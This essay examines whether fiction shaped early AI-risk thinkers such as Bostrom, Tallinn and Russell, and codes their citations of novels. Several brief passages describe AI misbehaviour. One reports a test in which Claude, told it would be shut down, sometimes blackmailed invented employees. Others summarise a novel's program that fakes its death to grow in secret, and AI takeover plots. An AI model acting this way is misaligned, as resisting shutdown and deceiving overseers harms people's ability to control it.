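In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom suggested that if television, films and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we will overestimate the probability of whatever makes a good story, because it feels familiar. He called this the good-story bias. As an example, he asked when readers had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with nothing to replace it. He thought such an ending might be much more probable than one in which heroes drive off an army of robots, but nobody would enjoy watching it. To correct for the bias, he recommended raising our credence in boring hypotheses and lowering it in dramatic ones.

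Bostrom published this warning five years before Yudkowsky's essay on fictional evidence. It counts against the critics' view that he took his forecasts from films, since he told readers to distrust robot-war scenarios in particular. The warning is also a little convenient for him, because he thought that correcting for the bias might raise the total probability of existential disaster. He didn't measure the bias, so nobody can say how large the correction should be. He also wrote that "we" are at risk of the bias, and on his own theory, someone who never reads science-fiction novels could still absorb a sense of the future from films and television.

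Bostrom still wrote stories. He made the case for defeating ageing through a fable about a kingdom terrorised by a dragon, and turned a version of Pascal's wager into a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger from another dimension. In the fable that opens *Superintelligence*, some sparrows decide to find an owl's egg and raise the owl to help them. In Ough's retelling, a one-eyed sparrow called Scronkfinkle warns that they should first learn how to tame owls, and the others ignore him. Each story presents a point that Bostrom also argued for elsewhere in plain prose.

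Fairy tales are a more awkward case. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that stories about genies almost always have the same moral, that a carelessly worded wish turns into a curse. This is quite close to his example of a superintelligence that destroys the solar system to finish a sum, and much closer than anything in *The Terminator*. He could have absorbed the pattern in childhood without reading any science fiction. But nearly everybody hears such tales, including the many AI researchers who dismissed his worries, so hearing them can't explain why he became concerned and those researchers didn't. He may have noticed the likeness only later, when he needed an example that a magazine's readers would recognise.

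The sparrow fable stops before the egg hatches. Bostrom called it unfinished and wrote that nobody knows how it ends. If good stories distort our sense of what is likely, leaving out the ending was a sensible precaution, because a good or bad ending would have made that outcome seem more probable before he had argued for it.

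## What brought Tallinn and Russell to the concern?

Yudkowsky and Bostrom were both writing about superintelligence by their mid-twenties. Tallinn and Russell became concerned about its dangers in mid-career. Tallinn, who was in his late thirties and rich from Skype, credits Yudkowsky's essays. Russell was about fifty and had co-written the standard AI textbook. He credits a comic novel about literary critics with giving him the question he later worried about.

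### Tallinn's four accounts

Tallinn has told the story of his conversion at least four times, and the versions don't quite match.

Popular Science's 2018 profile of Tallinn, *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, begins in 2007, when he had sold his Skype shares and was looking for something to do. He came across "Staring into the Singularity", the essay in which the teenage Yudkowsky had taken up Vinge's idea, and was hooked. He discovered that Yudkowsky had written more than a thousand other pieces, so he wrote a program to collect them, put them in chronological order and format them for his iPhone. Reading them took him most of a year.

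In an on-stage interview the same year, Tallinn credited an argument instead of that essay. Recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion, had persuaded him most. He knew the idea was Good's, but he had met it in Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog Yudkowsky shared with Robin Hanson.

In a first-person account for Edge, from about 2015, Tallinn said he read Yudkowsky in 2009, during a lawsuit over Skype's technology that kept him from his usual work there. He recalled the argument that powerful AI will not turn out well unless people work to make it do so. He later told the physicist Steve Hsu, in Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk* (2026), that he had stumbled on Yudkowsky's writings in 2008, "or was it even 2007".

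The dates are fairly easy to reconcile. Tallinn could have found the old essay in 2007, read the blog through 2008 and finished in 2009. Yudkowsky was still adding to the blog throughout 2008, so many of the thousand pieces did not exist in 2007. Only the lawsuit is hard to fit, because Tallinn finished reading before he met Yudkowsky in 2009, so a year of reading can hardly have begun that year.

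The accounts also differ about what convinced Tallinn, and Yudkowsky's 1996 essay is the weaker candidate. Only the Popular Science profile names the essay, whose opening makes a good start to a magazine article because it runs from the first living molecule to an ending "in less than thirty years". The profile presents those words as a prediction that humanity will cease to exist, but when Yudkowsky wrote them he still hoped for superintelligence and did not fear it. The essay could have made Tallinn curious, but the reasons to be afraid were in the blog posts of a decade later.

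Vinge's difficulty with a plot reached Tallinn indirectly, through page 47 and then Yudkowsky's essay, and helped catch his attention if the profile is right. Tallinn might have found the blog anyway, since he was looking for a new subject and Yudkowsky was publishing constantly.

The best evidence from the time is the email, quoted in Popular Science, that Tallinn sent Yudkowsky when he had finished. In it he agreed that preparing for AI that surpasses human intelligence was "one of the top tasks for humanity". The email suggests that he had followed an argument and accepted it. They then met at a Panera Bread in Millbrae, California, and talked for four hours. Yudkowsky remembered that Tallinn understood the details, which he said was very rare.

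### Looking for the bug

Tallinn says he tests arguments as he would test a program. A programmer learns what it means to specify a thought completely, because the computer will not fill in the gaps. When he reads an argument, he asks whether a machine could in principle follow it or whether the author is using a metaphor to blur two different things. If he cannot find a bug, he gives the argument some credence. He says he tested Yudkowsky's arguments this way and they held up.

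This account of how he changed his mind is flattering, and he gave it years later. Another remark is more persuasive because it is less flattering. When Hsu asked him in 2026 whether he lost sleep over AI, he said no. According to the Manifold transcript, he explained that he worries only through conscious reasoning, and that his intuitive side is "kind of clueless" about the risk. Friends have told him he would be more effective if he trained himself to feel alarmed. He had said something similar in 2020.

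Tallinn describes having reasons to fear AI but never quite coming to feel dread. If films or novels had caused his concern, he would more probably have felt dread first and looked for reasons afterwards. Fiction may still have influenced him, because a reader can take an assumption from a novel, such as that machines will one day outgrow people, without being frightened by it.

### The engineer and the philosopher

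After the meeting Tallinn gave the Singularity Institute $5,000. By 2018 he had given it more than $600,000 and Bostrom's institute at Oxford more than $310,000. He was by then funding 11 organisations in the hope that one of their approaches would work. In 2012 he spent nearly $200,000 to start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Huw Price and Martin Rees, and he later helped found the Future of Life Institute. He also invested early in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. He told Hsu in Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn* (2024) that he invested to have a voice in such companies and to displace investors who did not care about the danger.

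Tallinn has described how Price, a philosopher, joined him. Price had heard the arguments about existential risk many times without taking them very seriously, and changed his mind because somebody with a reputation for practical work in software did. Price had told the story himself in the *New York Times* in January 2013. In Copenhagen in 2011, he had shared a taxi with a man who had spent his career with computers and thought that AI was as likely to kill him as cancer or heart disease.

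Tallinn influenced Price by the definition used here, and no novel was involved. But this case fits poorly with the claim that argument alone moved the founders, because Price already knew the arguments and they did not move him until Tallinn was the one making them.

Science fiction may even have delayed people like Price. In 2020 Tallinn told Hsu, in Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn*, that people who worry about AI constantly meet the reply that "this is just science fiction". A respected engineer who shares the worry is a good answer to that reply, because his work is obviously not fiction. If Price had dismissed the arguments partly because they sounded like a film plot, fiction made him slower to worry. That is a guess about Price, but critics of the concern seldom consider that fiction could have this effect.

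Tallinn also tried to recruit other rich people, but a good reputation was not always enough to persuade them. The investor Peter Thiel told him it would not work, and Tallinn had very little success after a great many conversations with billionaires. He said the two who did take up the cause, Elon Musk and Dustin Moskovitz, had become interested independently of him.

### Tallinn's novels and films

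Tallinn grew up in Soviet Estonia and described himself to Hsu's colleague in 2026 as "a massive nerd" who mostly read books, but he did not say which ones. He very likely read some science fiction, since it was popular in the Soviet Union and his physics thesis was about crossing interstellar distances by warping spacetime. In his three *Manifold* interviews, nobody asked whether fiction had influenced his views on AI.

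They did ask Tallinn about his favourites. His favourite film was *Before Sunrise*, a romance set in Vienna. No book stood out for him, but he named two science-fiction novels he had liked. One was Robert Charles Wilson's *Spin*, which was on his mind because he had discussed it the day before. The other appears to have been Daniel Suarez's *Daemon*, although the Manifold transcript garbles the author's name.

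In Suarez's novel *Daemon*, a games designer dies and leaves behind a program that kills people, recruits followers and takes control of companies. Tallinn had himself spent a decade making computer games. Suarez published the book himself in 2006, and a large publisher reissued it in 2009. The timing narrowly allows Tallinn to have read it before he found Yudkowsky, but he has not said when he read it. The program also carries out its dead designer's plans and does not outgrow human intelligence, so the novel lacks the idea that Tallinn says persuaded him. His liking for the novel is at most weak evidence that it contributed to his concern.

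The dates are clearer for another novel, *Avogadro Corp*, which William Hertling published in 2011, two years after Tallinn met Yudkowsky. Tallinn used it to illustrate a concern he already had. In a 2019 interview with Palladium, *We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power*, he recommended the novel while explaining that an AI could be dangerous without being able to do everything a person can. In the story, an AI intercepts and rewrites people's emails, and soon it has military power and nobody knows where it is. Tallinn added that he did not endorse the book's ending.

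Tallinn has also used a story to argue for hope. In 2020 Hsu asked him for the strongest argument against worrying about AI. One of his answers, which he called "totally crazy", was that a superhuman AI might keep people alive because doing so would take few resources. He explained this with a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which an AI wakes up and reasons that it is probably not the first in the universe. Such an AI might be kind to weaker beings because it would want older and stronger AIs to follow the same rule. Most of what Yudkowsky borrowed from novels in 1998 was also ways for people to survive.

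In the 2024 Manifold interview, Hsu observed that ordinary people can explain the whole problem by mentioning Skynet, the murderous computer network in *The Terminator*. Tallinn replied that people working on AI safety had been frustrated to see a picture of the Terminator beside everything they said or did, "but the movie is not actually bad". He said that a film has to be interesting and that a realistic AI disaster would not interest people. Tallinn was excusing the film with a point Bostrom had made in 2002 as a warning about forecasts.

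He was harder on stories in which robots become conscious and turn out to be just like us, which he associated with China and Japan and called "super unrealistic". Two years later he complained that people in Asia tend to confuse consciousness with competence and so expect advanced AI to become a new member of society. If stories encourage that mistake, fiction does shape what people expect of AI, though in this case it makes them less afraid.

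In 2024 Tallinn also mentioned Vinge, who had just died, and the Zones of Thought, the setting of *A Fire Upon the Deep*. By then he evidently knew how Vinge had kept superhuman minds away from his characters, but nothing shows that he knew this in 2007.

When Tallinn chooses his own comparisons, he usually picks real things. He says a superintelligence would be to us what we are to gorillas, or could dispose of us the way people chop down trees. When somebody calls people who worry about AI cranks, he cites LA-602, a Manhattan Project study of whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. In his Edge account, he said he asks people whether they can program. He talks about AI as a program with those who can, but has to use metaphors with everyone else, "which are necessarily imprecise". His examples are therefore better evidence about his audiences than about how he was persuaded.

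### Russell and *Small World*

Russell and Norvig ended the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) with a section called "What if we do succeed?". It opens with a scene from *Small World*, David Lodge's 1984 comic novel about literary scholars. A young man asks a panel of eminent theorists, in the textbook's paraphrase, what would happen if they were right. None of them seems to have thought about it. Russell and Norvig remarked that asking AI researchers what would happen if they succeeded can cause similar confusion.

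In the novel, the young man actually asks what follows if everybody agrees with you. The old critic chairing the discussion is delighted, because he takes the question to mean that critics need to disagree, and that anyone who won the argument would leave them with nothing to debate. Lodge was joking about academic vanity, and the joke involves no dangerous machines. *Small World* has almost nothing in common with the concern about AI except the form of a question.

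In *Human Compatible* (2019), his book for general readers, Russell says that the novel gave him that question, though it may only have given him an amusing way to put a question he already had. His parents had sold their house in Birmingham to Lodge, and Russell read *Small World* and its predecessor, *Changing Places*, around the time he moved to Berkeley in 1986. He enjoyed the coincidence that some of Lodge's academics move between thinly disguised versions of the same two places. The conference scene struck him, and it occurred to him then that somebody could ask the leaders of AI what would happen if they succeeded. He and Norvig began the textbook a few years later.

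Russell wrote this more than thirty years after the event, but it is better evidence than most late recollections, because a stranger who knew that he worried about AI would never have guessed that a comedy about literary theory had anything to do with it. The textbook also shows that at least one of its authors had connected the scene with AI by 1995. It doesn't show whether the scene came before the concern. Russell might have noticed the scene because he already wondered where his field was heading. He could also have found the question in Turing or Good, who had both asked what would happen if machines surpassed us.

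The novel probably prompted Russell's question, or at least led him to ask it sooner and more sharply, which counts as influence by the definition used here. This doesn't support critics who trace the fear to science fiction, because *Small World* isn't science fiction and contains nothing that would make a reader afraid of computers. If Russell's memory is right, defenders who say that stories only illustrated the concern are also slightly wrong about him.

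### From a question to a conviction

Russell's 1995 textbook section asked what would happen, but asking did not make him afraid. He writes in *Human Compatible* that the section allowed for good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion. The textbook's third edition, fifteen years later, discussed Good's intelligence explosion and Yudkowsky's work on making AI friendly, so by then Russell had met the main arguments in nonfiction. He says that by 2013 he was convinced the issue was possibly the most important one facing humanity. That November, at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London, he told an audience of mostly retired people that the arrival of superintelligent AI would be the biggest event in the human future.

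In April 2014 a radio network wanted to interview Russell about the film *Transcendence*. In it, activists shoot a man who, like Russell, is a Berkeley professor of AI, and his uploaded mind then threatens to take over the world. Russell saw the film in Boston and shrank down in his seat. That weekend he published an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They began with the film and warned readers not to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. Russell considers this article the start of his public commitment to the view that his own field might endanger humanity.

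*Transcendence* did not cause Russell's concern, though the article alone might suggest it did. He had already raised the concern in his talk at Dulwich five months earlier. The film gave him an occasion and a large audience for a public warning, and it may have brought that warning forward by some months.

Later in 2014, Russell set out his argument in a comment on Edge, and it does not resemble the film's plot. Tallinn summarised it in his own Edge account as a worry that machines will become more competent, not that they will be malevolent or angry. Russell described the problem in terms of optimisation. If a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the others to extreme values because the objective places no limits on them. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible for them.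 For example, a system that runs a factory and has an objective covering only output and cost will poison the river if that saves a little money.

Russell compared this with the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas. Like Bostrom's genies, these stories are too widely known to explain why he in particular came to worry. Russell also has a modern example, social media, which Tallinn repeated to Palladium after saying he had read a draft of Russell's new book. An algorithm rewarded for clicks can get them by choosing what people will like, but also by making people's views more radical, because users with more radical views click more predictably. These products already existed, so Russell did not need a film to think of the example.

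Russell did say that another work of art affected his thinking. He told *Quanta Magazine* in 2020 that he was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on the Paris Métro when he realised that the purpose of AI must have something to do with the quality of human experience. This contributed to his remedy rather than his fear, as he proposes building machines that learn what people want.

### Robots that hate people

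In *Human Compatible*, Russell complains that Hollywood plots about machines that mysteriously become conscious and hate humans miss the point. He asks readers to imagine a program whose code has been carefully analyzed and found to destroy humanity if anyone runs it. Learning that the program will also be conscious would not change the prediction, because what matters is the program's abilities. Tallinn makes the same objection to friendly robots in East Asian stories, so both men object to a mistake about machines and not just to gloomy endings.

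Russell has used fiction himself. In 2017 he worked with the Future of Life Institute on *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones use facial recognition to find and kill their victims. He appears at the end to warn viewers that the technology is close. But the drones do what their owners want, so the film is about people misusing a weapon, which is a different danger from a machine that nobody controls.

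### The checklist applied

| Question | Tallinn | Russell |
|---|---|---|
| What might a story have caused? | Curiosity, through an essay that owed something to Vinge | The question of what follows if AI succeeds |
| When did he first express the concern? | In an email by 2009 | As an open question in 1995, and as a conviction in 2013 |
| Does the story contain the idea? | *Daemon* does not; *Avogadro Corp* comes closer but is too late | No, only the form of the question |
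| What else could have supplied it? | Yudkowsky's blog, which he names | Turing, Good and, by 2010, Yudkowsky |
| Who recorded the link? | A journalist, for the essay; he claims none for any novel | He did, in 2019, with support from the 1995 textbook |
| Would someone uninfluenced leave the same evidence? | Very often, since many programmers like such novels | Often for the citation, less often for the recollection |
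| Would a trace have survived? | Probably not from childhood | Probably not from before 1995 |
| Is it one piece of evidence repeated? | Largely, since most of it rests on his memory | Partly, since both books concern the same scene |

The rest of Tallinn's email to Yudkowsky, and anything else he wrote between 2007 and 2009, would be useful evidence but is missing. A novel mentioned there, before he had any audience for his views on AI, would be much stronger evidence than his later favourites. A reading list from his Soviet childhood would be less useful, even if it included many books about robots. He read those books twenty years before he worried about AI, so Yudkowsky's essays would still be needed to explain why he began worrying when he did.

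In *Human Compatible*, Russell explains clearly where the question came from but says much less about what persuaded him, between 1995 and 2013, that the answer could be catastrophic. He may have been responding to progress in AI, to the outsiders' arguments, or to having time to think during a sabbatical in Paris. The book's account begins with Lodge, when Russell was already an academic, and does not cover what he read as a boy. An early fondness for Asimov would not be surprising in a computer scientist of his generation, but if it contributed to his concern, it did so only after he had spent a quarter of a century building the machines he now warns about.

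## What do the citations in the founding texts show?

Russell named a novel, *Small World*, as the source of one of his questions. Most writers on AI risk who mention fiction do so for other reasons, such as crediting a novelist, illustrating a point, or warning readers not to believe what they see in films. Counting every mention as a sign of influence would make fiction seem influential almost everywhere, so the mentions first need sorting by purpose.

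Nine texts from 1951 to 2026 show the range. The oldest is a talk by the mathematician Alan Turing, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". Good wrote two of them, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), a short article for an anthology, and the better-known paper in which he named the intelligence explosion (Good, 1966). Vinge's 1993 essay, Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, a statement by the Singularity Institute and Russell's *Human Compatible* are already familiar. *AI Risk & Opportunity* is Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early ideas, written while he ran the Singularity Institute.

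The newest text is *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words on the risks of powerful AI and what to do about them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published it on 26 January 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. He is not one of the founders, but his essay shows how somebody who builds these systems now writes about the danger.

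### Sorting the references

A reference here means a work of fiction that the author names or clearly alludes to, or a remark about fiction in general. It can have five functions:

- **Source:** the author says that fiction gave him the idea.
- **Priority:** the author says that a story had the idea early, but not that he got it there.
- **Illustration:** the story is an example of a point. A citation with no comment also counts as illustration.
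- **Warning:** the author says that stories mislead people about AI.
- **Opening:** the story supplies a title, a heading or a first scene.

Each work counts once per text for each function it serves. Doubtful cases are settled by the author's own words, not his biography. Stories that an author invents for the occasion, such as Bostrom's sparrows, do not count, and neither do comparisons added by journalists. Khatchadourian's use of a *Star Trek* episode to explain one of Bostrom's possible futures, for example, is not evidence about Bostrom. Stock phrases don't count either, so Good's 1962 joke that machines would at last give us "an effective deus ex machina" is not a reference to Greek drama.

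| Text | Part coded | References to fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Passage on machines taking control | Priority: *Erewhon* |
| Good, 1962 | Whole article | None |
| Good, 1966 | Passage on the intelligence explosion | Priority: science fiction in general. Illustration: a story about a machine that will not design a better one |
| Vinge, 1993 | Whole essay | Priority: "Bookworm, Run!", *The Tale of the Big Computer*, "Blood Music", "Kings Who Die", science-fiction writers in general. Illustration: "Blood Music", *Star Maker*, "True Names", *Dune*, "Runaround", *Vacuum Flowers*, "The Ethics of Madness" |
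| Bostrom, 2002 | Passage on good-story bias | Warning: films, television and novels |
| Singularity Institute, before 2013 | Passage on malice | Warning: robot rebellions |
| *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012 | Whole timeline | Priority: *R.U.R.*, "With Folded Hands", *Colossus*, *The Shockwave Rider*, *The Adolescence of P-1*. Illustration: seven works listed for comparison, three of them by Asimov |
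| Russell, 2019 | Passages on his question and on conscious machines | Source: *Small World*. Warning: Hollywood plots |
| Amodei, 2026 | Introduction, first two chapters and all five chapter headings, without footnotes | Opening: *Contact*, *2001*, *Player Piano*, "The Call of Cthulhu". Illustration: fictional role models. Warning: language like science fiction. None of the five: stories that AI systems read |

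Of the 38 references, 16 are illustrations, 12 give credit for priority, four are warnings, four are openings, and one fits none of the categories. Only one, *Small World*, is a source, and it is not science fiction.

These totals don't measure how often writers on AI risk mention fiction. Vinge and Muehlhauser account for 24 of the 38, and some passages were included because they mention fiction. The table is better evidence of how authors use the stories they mention.

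### Novelists who got there first

Turing expected machines to overtake "our feeble powers" soon after they began to think. He thought they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. The country in the novel has destroyed its machines for fear of what they might evolve into.

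Turing mentions Butler's *Erewhon* only after finishing his argument, which loses no step if we delete the novel. Deleting a story is a useful way to test whether an argument depends on it, but not to find out where the argument came from. Turing could have read *Erewhon* as a boy and remembered it when he started to think about computers, but he gives the novel only one clause, which isn't enough to tell.

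Turing's citation of *Erewhon* also shows how the label "novel" can mislead, because Butler had first made the argument in an essay. That essay, "Darwin among the Machines", appeared in 1863, nine years before the novel. In it, Butler wrote that people were creating their own successors and urged them to destroy every machine. *AI Risk & Opportunity* begins with the essay.

Vinge was the most open about fiction. Ten of the 32 numbered entries in his source list are stories or novels, two of them his own. He cited "Blood Music", *The Tale of the Big Computer* and "Bookworm, Run!" as signs that recognition of the coming "cataclysm" had spread since the 1960s. He used other stories to imagine what might follow. For instance, he thought a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble a repeating tape loop, and said the most chilling picture of this he had seen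 was in a Larry Niven story.

But the essay's forecast depends on how far computer hardware is from matching the brain, and none of the stories Vinge lists helps to settle that. He cited Hans Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years away, but he also considered that single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed. In that case, he wrote, the hardware of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude short, and the Singularity might never come.

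He also argued against some of the fiction he cited. In *Dune*, the law forbids "a machine in the likeness of the human mind". Vinge answered that automation gives such a large economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures somebody else gets it first. He used *Dune* as a well-known example of a policy he rejected and did not accuse the novel of misleading anyone, so the table counts the citation as an illustration. Another coder might reasonably call it a warning.

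Muehlhauser's timeline contains the best evidence in the table for critics of the concern. Twelve of the 35 works in its reference list are fiction, and he credited some of them with ideas as well as frightening endings. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines follow orders "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" by interfering with every part of human life and lobotomising people who resist. Williamson described the danger of a badly specified goal decades before Yudkowsky or Bostrom wrote about it.

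In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program learns to break into computers and copy itself onto them. It then works out how to make itself more intelligent, tries to protect itself and gather resources, and fakes its own death so it can grow in secret. These are several of the main steps in the modern argument about AI risk. Bostrom named the last one the "treacherous turn" more than thirty years later.

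So novelists published some of the founders' ideas before the founders did. That meets Skinner's requirement of real similarity better than any story about a robot rebellion could, but it doesn't show whether the founders had read those novels. Muehlhauser evidently knew the ideas he credited to stories before he did his historical research. In a comment under the timeline, he said there had been a remote chance that the research would turn up a good idea he had not met elsewhere, but it had not.

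A list of who was first can also leave out the stories that reached the most people. A reader who suggested adding *The Terminator* was asked what important new idea it had contributed, and agreed that it had probably contributed none. But a film that repeats old ideas to millions is more likely to have influenced a given person than an original novel they have never heard of.

Sometimes the nonfiction came first. In 1962 Good suggested that the first two ultraintelligent machines might be built in America and Russia, and that they would presumably decide to "connect themselves together into a single machine". He was cheerful about this, since it might lead to world government. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American and Soviet defence computers link up and take control of the world. If Good's article had come out after the novel, it would look like a clear case of borrowing.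 Jones may have read Good, or both men may have been thinking about the Cold War.

### Fiction in Amodei's essay

Amodei began with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's *Contact*. A panel asks an astronomer what one question she would ask an alien civilisation, and she chooses how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Amodei took his title from her answer.

Three of Amodei's five chapter headings also come from fiction, or seem to. The chapter on AI systems that escape control is called "I'm sorry, Dave", after HAL's refusal to obey an astronaut in *2001*. LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), a podcast that narrated the essay, lists the later headings "Player piano" and "Black seas of infinity". The first is the title of Kurt Vonnegut's 1952 novel about automation, and Amodei's chapter is about economic disruption. The second is a phrase from H. P. Lovecraft's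 "The Call of Cthulhu".

None of these is a premise. Amodei's main evidence that AI might act against people comes from tests of Anthropic's Claude and competing systems. In one experiment, researchers told Claude that it would be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the invented employees who could shut it down. Amodei used HAL to tell readers what kind of danger the chapter was about. Yudkowsky's (2006) draft on AI as a global risk opens instead with a remark by the biologist Jacques Monod and a complaint by Yudkowsky's father, a physicist. A reader who saw only the opening paragraphs would conclude that Amodei, rather than Yudkowsky, had grown up on science fiction.

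Amodei also complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people worried about AI had become the most prominent. He said they used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" to demand extreme action without enough evidence. This seems slightly at odds with his headings, though he was objecting to a way of arguing, not to films.

One reference fits none of the five categories. It concerns the text used to train AI systems, which includes many stories about AIs that rebel against humanity. Amodei suggested that these stories might shape a system's expectations about its own behaviour and so cause it to rebel. He also thought that a system might pick up a power-hungry personality from fiction. He treated fiction as a possible cause of the danger, so his argument would lose a step without the stories. But this doesn't show whether stories made Amodei afraid.

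Amodei's title, *The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes Sagan, as the opening paragraph shows. Without that paragraph, a reader could reasonably argue that Amodei was alluding to Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, because the titles are similar and both works are about computers that might escape human control. Looking for influence by matching words can therefore be misleading.

### A passage with two possible codes

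In the 1966 paper, Good remarked that people seldom made his point outside science fiction, and then mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one. The table lists this as an illustration because he did not say the story gave him the idea.

A second coder could point to the 1962 article, where Good wrote, without mentioning a story, that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself by designing a much better one. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. The article is equally consistent with two readings. The story may have been an illustration, since Good had already made the point without it. Or he may have read the story before 1962, taken the problem from it and left it out of the article, which would make the story the source and the later paper the fuller acknowledgement.

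The dates don't help much, because the two versions were written only months apart. Good based the 1966 paper on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note that flyingpenguin reproduces, and he finished the first draft in April 1963. The story's publication date would be more useful, because if the story came out after the 1962 article, it cannot have been the source.

Either way, the story could explain only one difficulty that Good discussed. He had the main idea earlier. In the 1962 article he traced his use of the word "explosive" to a statistical journal of 1951. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", which could lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". He added that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving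 people. He doesn't refer to any fiction in the passage, though he may have read some.

Researchers who study texts usually have two people code them independently and then correct the rate of agreement for chance. Suppose two coders agreed on 32 of the 38 references, or 84%. If both used the categories about as often as the table does, guessing alone would make them agree about 30% of the time. The corrected figure, known as Cohen's kappa, would be

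(0.84 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 0.77,

on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many researchers would accept 0.77. But the six disagreements would probably be about whether a story was a source, a predecessor or an example, which is exactly what critics and defenders are arguing over. Nobody is likely to disagree about whether a chapter heading is a chapter heading.

### Influences that nobody cites

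Even perfect coding would reveal only the influences that authors chose to mention. MacRoberts and MacRoberts (1986), in *Quantitative Measures of Communication in Science*, estimated how many influences go unmentioned. They took 15 papers on the history of genetics, a subject they knew well, and worked out from each text which earlier works had influenced it. The papers cited only about 30% of those works.

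The sample was small, and two readers had to judge what counted as an influence. They could detect only influences that had left a trace in the text, so they would have missed a novel that made someone choose genetics at fourteen. The 30% is therefore probably too high for influences of that sort.

A rough calculation shows how little an empty reference list proves. Suppose that scholars cite 30% of the novels that influenced a paper and 5% of the novels they had merely read. A missing citation then has a likelihood ratio of 70 ÷ 95, or about 0.74, which lowers a 20% probability that the novel influenced the paper to 16%. If embarrassment leads scholars to cite only 10% of the novels that influenced them, the ratio is 90 ÷ 95 and the probability falls only to 19%. The lack of fiction in the references of Good's 1962 article is therefore hardly any evidence that fiction didn't influence him.

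When an idea becomes common knowledge, people use it without citing the work it came from, and newer readers credit whoever they learned it from. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation" in the 1968 edition of *Social Theory and Social Structure*. For example, the word "robot" reached English from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, but engineers who use the word don't cite the play.

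The same thing is happening to the argument for AI risk. In the main text of his essay, Amodei credited nobody for the argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to seek power, and said that it went back "at least 20 years and probably much earlier". Muehlhauser's timeline puts a version of it in Ryan's 1977 novel, almost half a century before Amodei's essay. Perhaps the idea did pass from the novel through a chain of readers. Obliteration by incorporation would remove the evidence for such a chain, but it would also remove the evidence for one that started with a computer scientist, so we can't tell from a missing citation where the chain began.

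Scholars also have reasons not to cite novels. References help to persuade readers, as the sociologist Nigel Gilbert argued in *Referencing as Persuasion* (1977), and a story has no authority on whether something can happen. A reviewer may accept a doubtful journal article more readily than a good novel. People who write about AI risk have even more reason to avoid citing fiction. Khatchadourian reported in 2015 that Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex", a term from the science-fiction writer Asimov, to suggest that other people had read too much science fiction.

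The two texts with the most references fit this explanation. Vinge was a successful novelist who had no reason to hide it, and Muehlhauser was writing for a website whose readers enjoyed such books. Bostrom hoped to persuade philosophers who thought his subject was for cranks. Even if fiction had influenced all three equally, we would expect Bostrom to cite it less.

### Citations that mean very little

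Authors can also cite works that had little influence on them. In *How Status of Research Papers Affects the Way They Are Read and Cited*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) surveyed 9,380 authors in 15 academic fields. They asked how much 17,154 references, picked at random from the respondents' own papers, had influenced them. Respondents said that 54% of the references had influenced them little or not at all.

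So if we know only that a researcher cited a work, the work is slightly more likely than not to have made almost no difference. The survey relied on self-reports, which can be inaccurate, and some authors may have been reluctant to admit citing a paper they barely used.

The survey also found that citations to the most highly cited papers were two to three times more likely to reflect substantial influence. This finding does not apply to films. Researchers may cite a famous paper because they read it closely and built on it, but a writer who mentions HAL is usually relying on readers to have seen *2001*, and a more famous story serves that purpose better. For fiction, an obscure reference such as Russell's to *Small World* may well be stronger evidence of influence.

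Citation counts are most useful for testing a definite claim. Vinge's ten entries and Muehlhauser's twelve are evidence against the claim that the founders never took science fiction seriously. The claim that the argument consists of film plots is hard to reconcile with Good's 1962 article, which contains much of the argument and mentions no film plots. Neither count establishes what Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Tallinn or Russell would have believed if they had read different books.

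### Comparing a reading list with later writing

A better method starts with what a person read instead of what they cited. It requires a dated list of their reading, the full text of the books, and their own dated writing from before and after they read them. All three exist for very few people. They exist for Darwin, which is why we know so much about how Malthus influenced him.

Between 1837 and 1860, Darwin listed the books he had read in notebooks, usually with the dates. *Exploration and Exploitation of Victorian Science in Darwin's Reading Notebooks* (Murdock, Allen and DeDeo, 2017) used a topic model to compare the full texts of more than 600 of these books. A topic model is a program that finds words which tend to occur together, such as "reef", "coral" and "lagoon", and treats each group as a topic. It then describes every book as a mixture of topics, for instance 70% geology and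 30% travel.

The researchers measured how surprising each book was for someone who had just read the earlier ones. If a new book gives topic *i* a share *pᵢ*, and the earlier reading gave it a share *qᵢ*, then the surprise is

Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ* ÷ *qᵢ*).

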